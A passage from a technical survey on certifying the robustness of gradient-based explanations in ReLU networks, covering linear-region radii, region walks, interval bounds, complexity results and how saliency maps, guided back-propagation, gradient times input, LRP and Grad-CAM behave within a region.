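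Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could learn from gradients what a model relies on. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied only on the image and another that relied only on the caption. Sixteen people used explanations to guess which half each model relied on. They were right 47% of the time with gradients, no better than chance, and 88% of the time with explanations that minimised infidelity for the removal of either half. Certifying the gradients as robust would not have made them more informative. The experiment was small, with about 32 guesses per method, and the more successful method had an advantage because it was built around the same two halves that people had to choose between.

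Evidence is mixed on whether more stable explanations tend to be less faithful. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that this reduced the gradient's instability from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable of the methods they compared but the least faithful. They measured faithfulness differently, by removing large sets of pixels and checking whether the change in the logit correlated with those pixels' scores.

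A stable gradient can also fail to explain the decision. The two-input network rejects the application at (0.4, 0.6), and the gradient is (0, 0) at that point and for some distance around it. By this explanation, neither feature matters, but increasing both to reach about (0.78, 1.10), a distance of 0.63, brings the application to the approval threshold.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain this geometrically. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision border, so it shows the most direct way to change the decision. In a ReLU network, the nearest piece of the border may belong to a different linear region from the input. The gradient at the input is then perpendicular to the extension of some other piece, and the point on that extension closest to the input may not lie on the actual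 border. They prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, it differs from the direction perpendicular to the nearest piece by at most λ times the distance to that piece.

If the nearest decision border lies inside the certified ball, λ is 0 and the gradient describes that border exactly. The gradient is therefore most informative about the decision when the certificate does not protect the label. Croce and colleagues found that the border lies inside the ball for at most about 1% of inputs in ordinary networks. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each photograph with the gradient at the nearest decision border they could find. The difference was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one, although part of this drop may reflect smaller gradients.

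Stability can be the wrong goal for people who want to know how to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both vary continuously with the input and point towards a helpful change whenever one is within the user's reach.

One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person contrasts enough with the background. In a simplified version, let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. The website accepts the picture if |x| is at least 1, and users can change x by at most 1. At x = 0.5, the only way to succeed is to raise x, and at x = −0.5 the only way is to lower it. A continuous explanation that is positive at 0.5 and negative at −0.5 must be zero somewhere in between. But every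 user in between can succeed by raising or lowering x, and an explanation of zero doesn't show them which change works.

A ReLU network can compute the score |x| exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its gradient is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, which correctly gives the direction that increases the score everywhere except at 0, where the gradient jumps. The region radius at x is |x|, so it is rightly small near 0, where that direction is about to reverse. Training that replaced the jump with a wide flat zone would give larger certificates, but the gradient would be a less accurate guide to how to increase |x|.

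### Should the explanation change when the output does?

Kiourti and colleagues object that the usual measures of robustness largely ignore changes in the model's output. Two images can look alike to a person while the network gives them very different scores, and then it is unclear why their explanations should match. They therefore count an input x′ as similar to x only if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ρ,

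where F is the logit of the class predicted for x. Their measure is the average L2 distance between the explanation of x and those of similar inputs. If we set δ to 0.5 in the two-input network, (1, 0.9) is not similar to (1, 1), because the output falls by 0.8. The unchanged gradient at (1, 0.9) would then not count as evidence of robustness.

They aim to judge the explanation method separately from the network. On each of three image collections, they trained one accurate network and one poor one. An older measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks, while theirs gave the same order for both. This is some evidence that the new measure depends less on network quality. However, the measure by definition also depends on the size of the scores. Dividing all of a method's scores by 10 would make it look ten times as robust, so a consistent ranking may partly reflect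 which methods produce small numbers.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) had made a similar argument in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They hold that an explanation should vary when the model behaves differently, and note that a network can reach the same label by activating different neurons. One of their measures divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the logits, so it allows a large change in the explanation if the logits also change a lot.

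Both arguments are good reasons not to demand equal explanations for all inputs that look alike, but they are less convincing against a guarantee for a single linear region. No neuron switches within the region, so the network applies the same linear rule throughout, and the gradient exactly predicts the fall in the output from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9). The gradient explains how the output depends on the features, and this dependence is the same at both points. A constant gradient would also score perfectly on both measures, because they penalise only changes in the explanation.

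This reply will not satisfy a rejected applicant at (1, 0.9) who wants to know why an almost identical applicant at (1, 1) was successful, because both would receive the explanation (6, 8). The rejected applicant also needs the score and the threshold. The score of 1.2 is 0.3 below the threshold, so with a slope of 8, x₂ would have to be just over 0.0375 higher for the applicant to succeed.

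## Certifying gradient explanations beyond one region

In the two-input network, the gradient at (1, 1) is (6, 8). If x₁ rises while x₂ stays at 1, no neuron switches until x₁ reaches 2. Beyond that point, z₃ and u₂ are also on, the output is 6x₁ + 7x₂ − 11, and the gradient is (6, 7) however far x₁ rises. Few users would care about this change, but a certificate based on one region can't extend past that region's border.

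A certificate can cover more perturbations if it allows the gradient to change a little, but it then has to account for the gradient in every region that the perturbations can reach. One method is to visit these regions one at a time. Another is to calculate a range that contains all their gradients without visiting the regions.

### Walking from region to region

Jordan and colleagues designed GeoCert, an algorithm that searches linear regions to find the exact decision distance. It keeps a list of the sides it has found, starting with those of the input's own region, and always takes the side nearest to the input. If the label changes there, the distance to that side is the decision distance. If not, GeoCert enters the region behind it and adds that region's sides to the list. The label cannot change closer to the input than the nearest side on the list, so the search can stop early and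 still give a valid certificate.

The same walk can certify a gradient explanation if it stops at the first side behind which the gradient differs from the original by more than some tolerance. In the two-input network, the input (2, 2) has the gradient (6, 8) and an L2 region radius of 0.707. Suppose we accept any change with an L2 norm of up to 3. The walk crosses sides at distances of 0.707, 0.832 and 1, and the regions behind them have the gradients (4, 10), (6, 7) and (7, 6). These differ from (6, 8) by 2.83, 1 and 2.24, so the walk continues. At a distance of 1.6, u₁ switches off and the gradient drops to (0, 0), so the certified radius is 1.6, more than twice the region radius.

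This would take far longer on a real network. Each distance requires solving a separate linear or quadratic program, and a region can have as many sides as the network has hidden neurons. Regions in ordinary networks are also so small that a walk to any useful distance would cross an enormous number of them.

### Brightness, patches and shifts

*Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* (Munakata, Urban and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of these regions by restricting how the image can change. It considers changes in brightness, a patch of varying density over part of the image, and a shift of the whole image. It combines two of these changes at a time, so two numbers describe each altered image.

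The altered images then form a two-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space of digit images, and the linear regions cut this surface into polygons. Two earlier results, neither proved for this exact setting, give a rough idea of how much the lower dimension helps. Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the number of activation patterns falls from about N⁷⁸⁴ to about N², where N is the number of neurons. Gaines and Bi's bound on the average number of sides per region falls from 1,568 to 4.

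To find the polygons, Munakata and colleagues write the perturbation itself as layers of a ReLU network. Darkening a pixel of value x by β gives max(0, x − β), which is an ordinary ReLU neuron whose input is β. A patch adds its density to the pixels it covers, and a shift blends each pixel's value linearly with another's, so both are affine. The result must also stay between 0 and 1, which takes two ReLUs per pixel:

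min(1, max(0, v)) = 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, v)).

For 784 pixels, this adds 1,568 neurons. These layers go in front of the classifier, and together they form a larger ReLU network whose only inputs are the two perturbation parameters.

An activation pattern of the larger network also fixes the state of every neuron in the classifier. The gradient of each logit with respect to the image is therefore constant within each polygon. (Munakata and colleagues derive this by dividing one derivative by another, which isn't valid when several pixels change at once, but the conclusion is correct.)

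For example, darkening both features of (1, 1) by θ gives the input (max(0, 1 − θ), max(0, 1 − θ)). With one parameter, the polygons become intervals, and neurons switch at θ = 1/7, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. Computing the gradient at one point in each of the five intervals gives (6, 8) below 1/7 and (0, 0) in the other four, so we now know the explanation for every amount of darkening.

Next, Munakata and colleagues compare the saliency map of the altered image with the expected map. Darkening the image should leave the map unchanged, while shifting the image should shift the map with it. They sum the differences over all classes and call a set of perturbations robust if the total never exceeds a threshold. When the map should stay fixed, one sample per polygon is enough, because both maps are constant there. When the map should move, the expected map varies within the polygon, but the difference is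 a convex function of the parameters, so its maximum is at a corner and a standard solver can find its minimum.

### Following the outermost border

Even with two parameters, visiting every polygon can take too long. Munakata and colleagues therefore look for the outermost border between robust and non-robust perturbations. Their search starts at the unaltered image and moves outwards until it reaches a polygon where the difference crosses or comes close to the threshold, then follows the border from polygon to polygon. The search needs some tolerance because the difference jumps between polygons instead of passing smoothly through the threshold.

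The first border the search finds may surround only a small island of non-robust perturbations. If the search finds robust polygons farther out while following such a border, it stops following the border and continues outwards. This saves time but weakens the guarantee. The area inside the outermost border can still contain islands that the search never visited, so only the polygons it checked are certified. Visiting every polygon inside that border would certify the whole area.

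They tested the method on ten MNIST digits and ten pictures of clothing, each with three pairs of perturbations, for a total of 60 runs per network size. Each run was limited to two hours. The networks with up to 800 neurons were fully connected, and the two largest were convolutional.

| Neurons in the classifier | Label search finished | Map search: only robust polygons | Map search: some not robust | Map search: unfinished |
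|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 14 | 35 | 11 |
| 200 | 60 | 19 | 27 | 14 |
| 400 | 60 | 30 | 13 | 17 |
| 800 | 60 | 28 | 3 | 29 |
| 2,028 | 60 | 15 | 4 | 41 |
| 14,824 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 56 |

Visiting every polygon was slower still. For the 100-neuron networks, 25 of the 60 runs reached the time limit, compared with 11 when the search followed the border. On the largest networks, nearly every search ran out of memory, even when it checked only labels. Searches for maps took longer than searches for labels, mainly because the tolerance around the threshold made them check many extra polygons.

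I wouldn't read much into the table's apparent increase in map robustness as networks grow from 100 to 400 neurons.

The threshold was 3 for every network, so networks with smaller gradients pass more easily. Munakata and colleagues say they have no clear criterion for choosing it.

Still, the maps reveal problems that don't appear in the labels. As the brightness of one handwritten 8 changed, the network kept the correct label, but its saliency map degraded badly. Someone testing only the label would have judged this whole range of brightness safe.

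### Why an exact search cannot be fast in general

An exact answer can be infeasible to compute when an attacker can change every pixel instead of only two parameters. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting linear regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. With three or more hidden layers, even estimating the number of regions to within an exponential factor is NP-hard.

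Their proof that the exact distance to the nearest change of gradient is hard to compute for networks with two hidden layers also applies to the simpler question of whether the gradient changes within a given box. They turn a logical formula with n variables into a network with n inputs, so that each corner of the unit cube represents one way of setting the variables to true or false. The output has a peak of height 1/(n + 1) at every corner that satisfies the formula and is zero away from these peaks, so it is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution.

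The gradient is zero at the centre of the cube. A certificate that it stays zero throughout a slightly larger cube would prove that the formula has no solution, and no polynomial-time method can decide for every formula whether it has a solution unless P = NP.

The problem remains hard even when some error is allowed. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) studies the largest gradient norm over a set of inputs, which equals the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change there. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, the paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c), for any c > 0, when distances are in the L1 or L-infinity norm. Here d is the size of the network's description, so a polynomial-time estimate can be off by a factor almost as large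 as that size.

The largest change in the gradient is just as hard to estimate as the largest gradient norm. Let g be the gradient at the input, M the largest gradient norm in the ball, and Δ the largest distance between g and any gradient in the ball. By the triangle inequality, the larger of ‖g‖ and Δ lies between M/2 and 2M. Since ‖g‖ is easy to compute, a good estimate of Δ would also give a good estimate of M.

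These results concern the worst case, and small networks can be manageable. Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact value with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron's state is a variable that equals 0 or 1, and the program describes both the forward pass and the backward pass that yields the gradient. For networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, the computation took 69 seconds on average over an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, with all 784 pixels free to change.

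Random sampling and FastLip are faster than computing the largest norm exactly, but less accurate. Random sampling underestimated the exact value by 42%. FastLip gave a valid upper bound in 0.002 seconds but overestimated the exact value by 63%, and by 388% on networks trained with synthetic data.

The program could also find the exact worst change in an explanation. Subtracting the linear function g·x from the network's output gives another ReLU network, whose gradients are the original gradients minus g.

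### Enclosing the gradient in intervals

Wicker and colleagues give up exactness for speed. They let each feature vary within an interval, usually from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and compute lower and upper bounds on every entry of the gradient. An explanation is δ-input-robust if, for each feature i, the largest and smallest derivatives within the box formed by these intervals differ by at most δᵢ. A region certificate is the special case in which every δᵢ is 0.

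The limits come from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. Take the two-input network at (1, 1) with ε = 0.2, so that both features lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The forward pass gives these ranges:

- z₁ lies between 1.4 and 2.6 and z₂ between 1.2 and 2.8, so both are on.
- z₃ lies between −1.4 and −0.6, so it is off.
- u₁ lies between −0.4 and 2.4 and u₂ between −2.4 and 0.4, so either might be on or off.

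The backward pass works from the output to the inputs. A ReLU has a slope of 1 if its neuron is on, 0 if it is off, and somewhere from 0 to 1 if the neuron is uncertain. The output's derivative with respect to u₁ is therefore between 0 and 2, and with respect to u₂ between 0 and 1. The value a₁ enters both neurons with weight 1, so its derivative is between 0 and 3. The value a₂ enters u₁ with weight 1 and u₂ with weight −1, so its derivative is between −1 and 2. Multiplying by the weights of the first layer gives

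∂f/∂x₁ = 2 × [0, 3] + 1 × [−1, 2] = [−1, 8],

∂f/∂x₂ = 1 × [0, 3] + 3 × [−1, 2] = [−3, 9].

Only two gradients occur in this square, (6, 8) and (0, 0), so the true ranges have widths of 6 and 8, while the calculated ones have widths of 9 and 12. The calculated ranges always contain the true ones, so any guarantee based on them is valid.

With ε = 0.1, no neuron is uncertain and the method returns exactly (6, 8). The largest ε at which interval arithmetic finds no uncertain neuron is therefore a lower bound on the L-infinity region radius. In this example the bound equals the exact radius, 1/7. In a deep network it would usually be well below the exact radius, but the whole calculation takes about as much compute as four forward passes, while the exact radius takes one pass per input feature.

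The method works for any monotonic activation function, including smooth ones such as tanh, so it does not rely on linear regions. Wicker and colleagues also explain how to extend it to functions with a limited number of peaks and valleys.

It can also cover changes to the network. Each weight W then varies between W − γ|W| and W + γ|W|, so the calculation has to multiply two uncertain numbers. If their midpoints are a and b and their half-widths are r and s, the product lies within

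ab ± (|a|s + r|b| + rs).

For a weight of 2 ± 0.1 and a derivative of 3 ± 0.3, this bound gives a range from 5.07 to 6.93. The true minimum is 5.13, so the bound is slightly loose even here, although Wicker and colleagues describe it as exact in nearly every case. The resulting certificate covers small tampering with the weights, which a region certificate does not.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

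In the example, interval arithmetic gives too wide a range for u₂ because it combines values of a₁ and a₂ that can't occur together. Its minimum of −2.4 uses the smallest a₁, which occurs when both features are 0.8, and the largest a₂, which occurs when both are 1.2. Within the square, u₂ equals x₁ − 2x₂ and never rises above −0.4, so the neuron is always off, but the method has to treat it as uncertain.

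Each further layer repeats this mistake with ranges that are already too wide. Suppose a neuron adds 256 inputs, each of which can change by 1, and the changes have random signs. They mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 16, but the interval must include changes as large as 256. A few such layers can leave nearly every neuron's slope uncertain. The backward pass multiplies these slopes together, which widens the ranges again.

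Wicker and colleagues could certify convolutional networks with over half a million parameters, but not VGG16, an image network with 16 layers of weights. Their method also excludes pooling and batch normalisation. A mixed-integer program would give tighter ranges, but it would take too much computation for networks of this size.

### Training with the bounds

Ordinary networks are hard to certify in this way, so Wicker and colleagues add the calculated widths to the training loss:

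loss + α (δ₁ + … + δₙ).

The extra penalty term is zero only if the calculation proves that the gradient is constant throughout the box. Like ROLL, it therefore pushes the network towards being linear around the training inputs. On a dataset of points in a plane, an extremely strong penalty turned the network into a linear classifier.

The main test is whether an attacker could produce a particular misleading explanation. For two financial datasets, Adult and German Credit, the attacker wants gender among the five most important features. For the images, the attacker wants the explanation to highlight a small square near a corner. An input counts as certified if no gradient in the calculated range is close enough to the attacker's target.

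The cost in accuracy varied widely across the six datasets:

- On Adult and German Credit, accuracy did not fall.
- On MNIST, it fell by about 2 percentage points for every 0.01 added to the ε used in training.
- On chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) it fell by 3 points, and on pictures of skin conditions (DermaMNIST) by 5.
- On pictures of blood cells (BloodMNIST) it fell by 20 points, while the share of certified inputs rose from 0% to 73%.

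For the X-rays and skin pictures, they trained with ε = 0.01 and tested with ε = 0.025, or about six brightness steps in every pixel. The test value is at least 40 times the median L-infinity region radius that Lee and colleagues measured for an ordinary MNIST network, although the data and networks differ. The certificates for weight changes covered changes of up to 2.5% in each weight.

The ordinary network for chest X-rays resisted attacks well and would have seemed robust from those tests alone, but the method could not certify its explanations. Either the network was vulnerable to a better attack or the bounds were too loose, and the experiment does not show which.

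The guarantee is also weaker than a guarantee that the gradient stays constant. In a separate MNIST test, where the attacker's only aim is to change the explanation as much as possible, the failure threshold was 2, measured relative to the size of the original gradient, so an explanation could change by its own length without counting as a failure.

For fully connected MNIST networks, the targeted certificates extended to ε = 1, which covers every possible image, so no image could make the explanation highlight one of the chosen corners. This is a strong guarantee, but it may hold partly because the explanation depends little on the image.

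Training for certified predictions also helps explanations. On the chest X-rays, Wicker and colleagues report an average δ of 10.2 after ordinary training and 0.026 after training with interval bounds on the output. They report that their own method lowers δ by another two orders of magnitude.

Experience with labels suggests that tighter bounds may not improve such training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that training with tighter approximations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals. One reason is that training with interval bounds changes the network so that those bounds become tighter. The best current methods for labels combine intervals with adversarial training, which might also reduce the loss of accuracy for explanations.

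### Later uses of gradient bounds

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses bounds on the gradient to stop networks from relying on irrelevant features, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. People mark the irrelevant parts of each training image. An earlier method penalised the gradient with respect to those parts only at the training image, but the gradient could be small there and large nearby. The paper's method, R4, penalises that gradient's largest norm over a set of changes to the marked parts.

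They estimate this maximum by random sampling, by adversarial search, and by calculating an upper bound. Only the upper bound, used in the version called Cert-R4, can provide a guarantee. Across their experiments, R4 reduced errors on test data by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. R4 leaves the gradient for the relevant features free to change, so its aim differs from keeping the explanation stable.

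*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies similar techniques to training to certify how much an attacker could achieve by tampering with the training data. If such a method yields a range for each trained weight, one could in principle pass those ranges to Wicker and colleagues' method to bound the effect of the tampering on explanations. The ranges would have to be narrow for this bound to be useful.

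*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) changes the explanation method instead of bounding the gradient, and it uses random noise to certify explanation maps.

### Choosing a certificate

The methods differ in which perturbations they cover and how precisely they describe the gradient.

| Method | Perturbations covered | Guarantee | Size of networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
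| Region radius | A small ball | No change | 1,200 hidden neurons |
| Region walk (Munakata and colleagues) | Two parameters | Exact change in each polygon visited | Up to 2,028 neurons with some success |
| Mixed-integer program (Jordan and Dimakis) | A ball of useful size | Exact largest gradient norm | 60 hidden neurons on MNIST |
| Intervals (Wicker and colleagues) | A box of useful size | Upper bound on the change | Over 500,000 parameters, after special training |

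The region walk is the most informative method for a camera that has to work in poor light, because it shows which combinations of brightness and other changes alter the explanation. It does not cover an attacker who changes pixels independently. Intervals do, but one usually has to choose them before training, and they may be too wide to prove anything about an existing network. The region radius works on a fully connected network without retraining, if a very small ball is enough.

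The methods can also be combined. Jordan and Dimakis first propagate bounds through the network, and their slower, exact program then needs a 0-or-1 choice only for neurons whose range includes zero.

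## Explanation methods computed at a single input: which stay constant inside the region

The region certificate guarantees only that the gradient of each logit stays constant, so, as Noppel and Wressnegger point out, it does not cover every explanation method. The input's values, the hidden activations and the output probabilities all vary within the region, so how far the guarantee applies to a method depends on what the method uses besides the weights and the activation pattern.

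The published theorems below are labeled with their authors' names. The other results come from substituting a fixed activation pattern into each method's definition. Most of the numbers come from the two-input network at (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). These points lie in the same certified ball and have the same gradient, (6, 8), but the network outputs 2 at the first and 1.2 at the second.

### Saliency maps and rankings

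A saliency map depends only on the gradient, so it is constant wherever the gradient is. The map divided by its own maximum for display is also constant there. So are the ranking of the pixels and the set of the k most important ones (the top-k set), as long as the program breaks ties in a fixed way.

Noppel and Wressnegger cite taking absolute values and merging channels as a reason why results about the gradient may not apply to saliency maps in practice. When the gradient is constant inside a region, the saliency map is still constant there after these steps.

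A ranking of features by their derivatives can also stay the same after the gradient changes. Around (2, 2), the gradient first changes at a distance of 0.707, but x₂ still has the larger derivative up to a distance of 1.

Simonyan and colleagues averaged the saliency maps of ten cropped and mirrored sub-images of each photograph. Each sub-image has its own linear region. Cropping cannot make a perturbation larger, so the average stays constant for any perturbation smaller than the smallest of the ten region radii. They also used the maps to outline objects, learning the object's colours from the pixels in the top 5% of saliency and the background's from those in the bottom 30%. These two sets of pixels are fixed within the certified ball, but their colours can change, so the outline can still move.

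### Guided back-propagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided back-propagation to get sharper pictures of what activates a neuron. It changes how the backward pass treats each ReLU. Let z be the neuron's value in the forward pass and G the gradient that arrives from the layer above. In the notation of *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), slightly simplified, three methods pass on the following:

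- Ordinary back-propagation passes on G if z > 0, and 0 otherwise.
- DeconvNet, an older method, passes on max(0, G) whatever z is.
- Guided back-propagation passes on max(0, G) if z > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The guided back-propagation map is constant inside a linear region, so the region certificate covers it without any change. For each ReLU, the condition z > 0 either holds throughout the region or fails throughout it. The backward pass for a logit starts from the weights of the last layer, which are fixed. The values passed to the layer below are therefore fixed too, and so are their signs, which together with the condition z > 0 determine what the next ReLU blocks. The same argument applies at each layer down to the input.

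Guided back-propagation can give a different result from the gradient. At (3, 1), all five neurons of the two-input network are on. The backward pass reaches the first layer with the values 3, 1 and −1, which give the true gradient of (6, 7). Guided back-propagation sets the −1 to zero and returns (7, 6), which reverses the order of the two features. Both explanations are constant within an L2 distance of 0.555 from (3, 1).

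DeconvNet is even more stable. In a network without max-pooling it doesn't use the forward pass at all, so it returns (7, 6) for every input to this network, including (0.4, 0.6), where the true gradient is zero. (If the backward pass starts from the neuron's activation instead of from 1, both methods multiply the map by that activation. Only its proportions are then constant.)

This kind of stability may be worth little. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied a convolutional network with random weights and one hidden layer. They proved that, with enough filters, guided back-propagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. For 3 × 3 pixel colour filters, about a thousand are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.1.

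This is consistent with the map being constant inside each region, even though the image varies there. The map depends on the image only through the activation pattern, so it changes in steps at the borders, and a network with that many filters has very small regions.

Nie and colleagues saw the same insensitivity to class in a trained VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided back-propagation map was almost the same for every logit they tried, while the plain saliency map changed greatly. A certificate for guided back-propagation could therefore guarantee little more than a stable outline of the photograph's contents.

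### Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. At (1, 1) this gives (6, 8), and at (1, 0.9) it gives (6, 7.2), so it is not constant in the region.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes methods that describe how the output responds to small changes in the input from methods that describe how much each feature contributes compared with a baseline. Its example is a linear model of future capital, 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10) for every investor, so the next dollar should go into x₂. But for someone who has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the contributions compared with a baseline of zero are $105,000 and $10,000. The contributions differ between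 investors even though the model has a single linear region that covers every input.

The constant gradient does limit how fast the explanation can change. Let g be the gradient and move the input by δ without leaving the region. The score of feature i then changes by exactly gᵢδᵢ. If M is the largest absolute entry of g, the length of the total change is

√(Σ gᵢ²δᵢ²) ≤ M √(Σ δᵢ²) = M‖δ‖₂.

Within an L2 ball of radius r that fits inside the region, the explanation changes by at most M·r. No smaller bound is possible, because changing only the feature with the largest derivative by r changes the explanation by exactly M·r. At (1, 1), M is 8 and the region radius is 0.2, so the explanation can change by up to 1.6, or 16% of its length.

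For trained networks, the difference from a constant explanation is usually negligible because the balls are so small. An ordinary MNIST network has a median L2 radius of 0.0006, so the score of a fully white pixel can change by at most 0.06% within a ball of that radius. The more strongly trained ROLL network has a median radius of 0.0297, which allows a change of at most about 3%.

The ranking needs its own check. Features i and j have equal scores where gᵢxᵢ = gⱼxⱼ, which is a hyperplane, so the usual formula gives its distance:

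|gᵢxᵢ − gⱼxⱼ| / ‖(gᵢ, gⱼ)‖_q.

The order of the two features cannot change within this distance or the region radius, whichever is smaller. At (1, 1), the distance and the radius are both 0.2. At (1.2, 1), the region radius is 0.32, but the scores are 7.2 and 8, and their order can change at a distance of 0.08. For a top-k set, the relevant distance is the smallest over all pairs with one feature in the set and one outside it.

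### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards through the layers to the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* introduced the method as an alternative to gradients, partly because the gradient at a point is not directly related to the function's value there.

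There are several rules for distributing relevance. Under the ε-rule, a neuron with value z and relevance R passes to each neuron below it the share

a w / (z + ε sign(z)) × R,

where a is the lower neuron's activation, w is the weight between the two, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Ancona and colleagues proved that this rule gives exactly gradient times input if ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity, ε is small enough to neglect, and z includes the neuron's bias, so that the biases absorb part of the relevance. The proof works backwards from the output. If a neuron's relevance is its activation times the gradient with respect to that activation, dividing by z leaves that gradient times the ratio of the ReLU's output to its input. This ratio equals the ReLU's slope, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

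In the two-input network at (1, 1), the relevance of u₁ is 2, which is split into 4 for z₁, 4 for z₂ and −6 for the bias of u₁. The next step assigns 6 to x₁, 8 to x₂ and a total of −6 to the remaining biases. The input scores are therefore (6, 8), the same as for gradient times input, and adding the −12 assigned to the biases gives the output of 2.

Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, where the third condition holds automatically. Ancona and colleagues also show that, in these networks, the equivalence extends to DeepLIFT when the reference input is zero. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's value with its value at that reference input.

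The bound of Mr therefore also applies to the ε-rule if the conditions hold. They don't hold when ε is noticeable, because the rule then multiplies each neuron's relevance by z / (z + ε sign(z)), which depends on the input and shrinks as the input approaches the neuron's border. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the rule as gradient times input because that calculation contains no fraction and so needs no ε, whose somewhat arbitrary value can distort the explanation.

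Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The αβ-rule, in the form that *EVO-LRP* (2025) gives, is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − β aⱼwⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁻) Rₖ,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a weight, α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. The denominators are no longer the neuron's own value, so the activations don't cancel and the scores depend on them throughout the region.

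With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores in the two-input network are (0.92, 1.08) at (1, 1) and (0.59, 0.61) at (1, 0.9). The score of x₁ falls by more than a third, although x₁ and both derivatives are unchanged. However, the scores add up to the output at both points, which many users would find easier to interpret than a bias of −12.

The γ-rule, which replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺, also has activations in its denominators. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) notes that people usually combine several rules for the best results and have to tune the rules' parameters to the dataset. An LRP map used in practice may therefore differ from gradient times input, even for a pure ReLU network. Every activation is an affine function of the input within the region, so interval arithmetic could bound such a map, but the constant gradient alone does not.

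### Probabilities and losses

Suppose the two-input network turns its output into a probability p with a sigmoid. The gradient of p is

p(1 − p) g.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.105 at (1, 1) and 0.178 at (1, 0.9), so the explanation grows from (0.63, 0.84) to (1.07, 1.42). Within the region radius, f varies between 0 and 4, so the factor varies between 0.018 and 0.25, and the length of the explanation between 0.18 and 2.5.

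The gradient's direction does not change, because g is constant inside the region, so the ranking and the rescaled saliency map are still certified. The gradient of the usual training loss behaves the same way. When the true label is the positive class, this gradient is −(1 − p)g, which nearly doubles in length between the two points.

With three or more classes, the direction can change as well. The gradient of the softmax probability of class c is

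p_c (g_c − Σₖ pₖgₖ),

where gₖ is the gradient of class k's logit. The probabilities act as weights in the sum, and they vary inside the region.

In a purely linear model with logits 0, x₁ and x₂ for classes A, B and C, the gradient of A's probability is −p_A(p_B, p_C). The more important feature is therefore the one that raises the logit of the more probable class among B and C. This is x₁ at (1, 0.9) and x₂ at (0.9, 1), so a small step reverses the ranking even though the logit gradients never change and the region radius is infinite. One can still bound the explanation, because the range of each logit in the ball limits each probability.

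The choice of output matters for guided back-propagation too. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied it to a model that answers questions about images, and started the backward pass from the probability of the predicted answer. Even in a pure ReLU network, a map computed this way would vary inside the region, but one computed from the logit would not.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks, works on the channels of a late layer. Each channel is a small image called a feature map. Let Aₖ be the feature map of channel k. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class's logit with respect to Aₖ over all positions, which gives a weight αₖ for the channel. The heat map is

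max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

Within a linear region, the derivatives depend only on the weights and activation pattern of the later layers, so every αₖ is constant. But the feature maps are activations, which vary linearly with the input, so before the final ReLU each cell of the heat map is an affine function of the input.

As an example, we can treat the three first-layer neurons of the two-input network as three feature maps with one cell each. Their weights are 2, 2 and −2 throughout the region. The heat map's only cell has the value 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8 at (1, 1) and 2 × 1.9 + 2 × 1.7 = 7.2 at (1, 0.9).

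If hᵢ is the gradient of cell i with respect to the input, the cell changes by at most r‖hᵢ‖_q within an Lp ball of radius r, and the final ReLU cannot make this change any larger. Before the ReLU, two cells with values mᵢ and mⱼ keep their order up to a distance of

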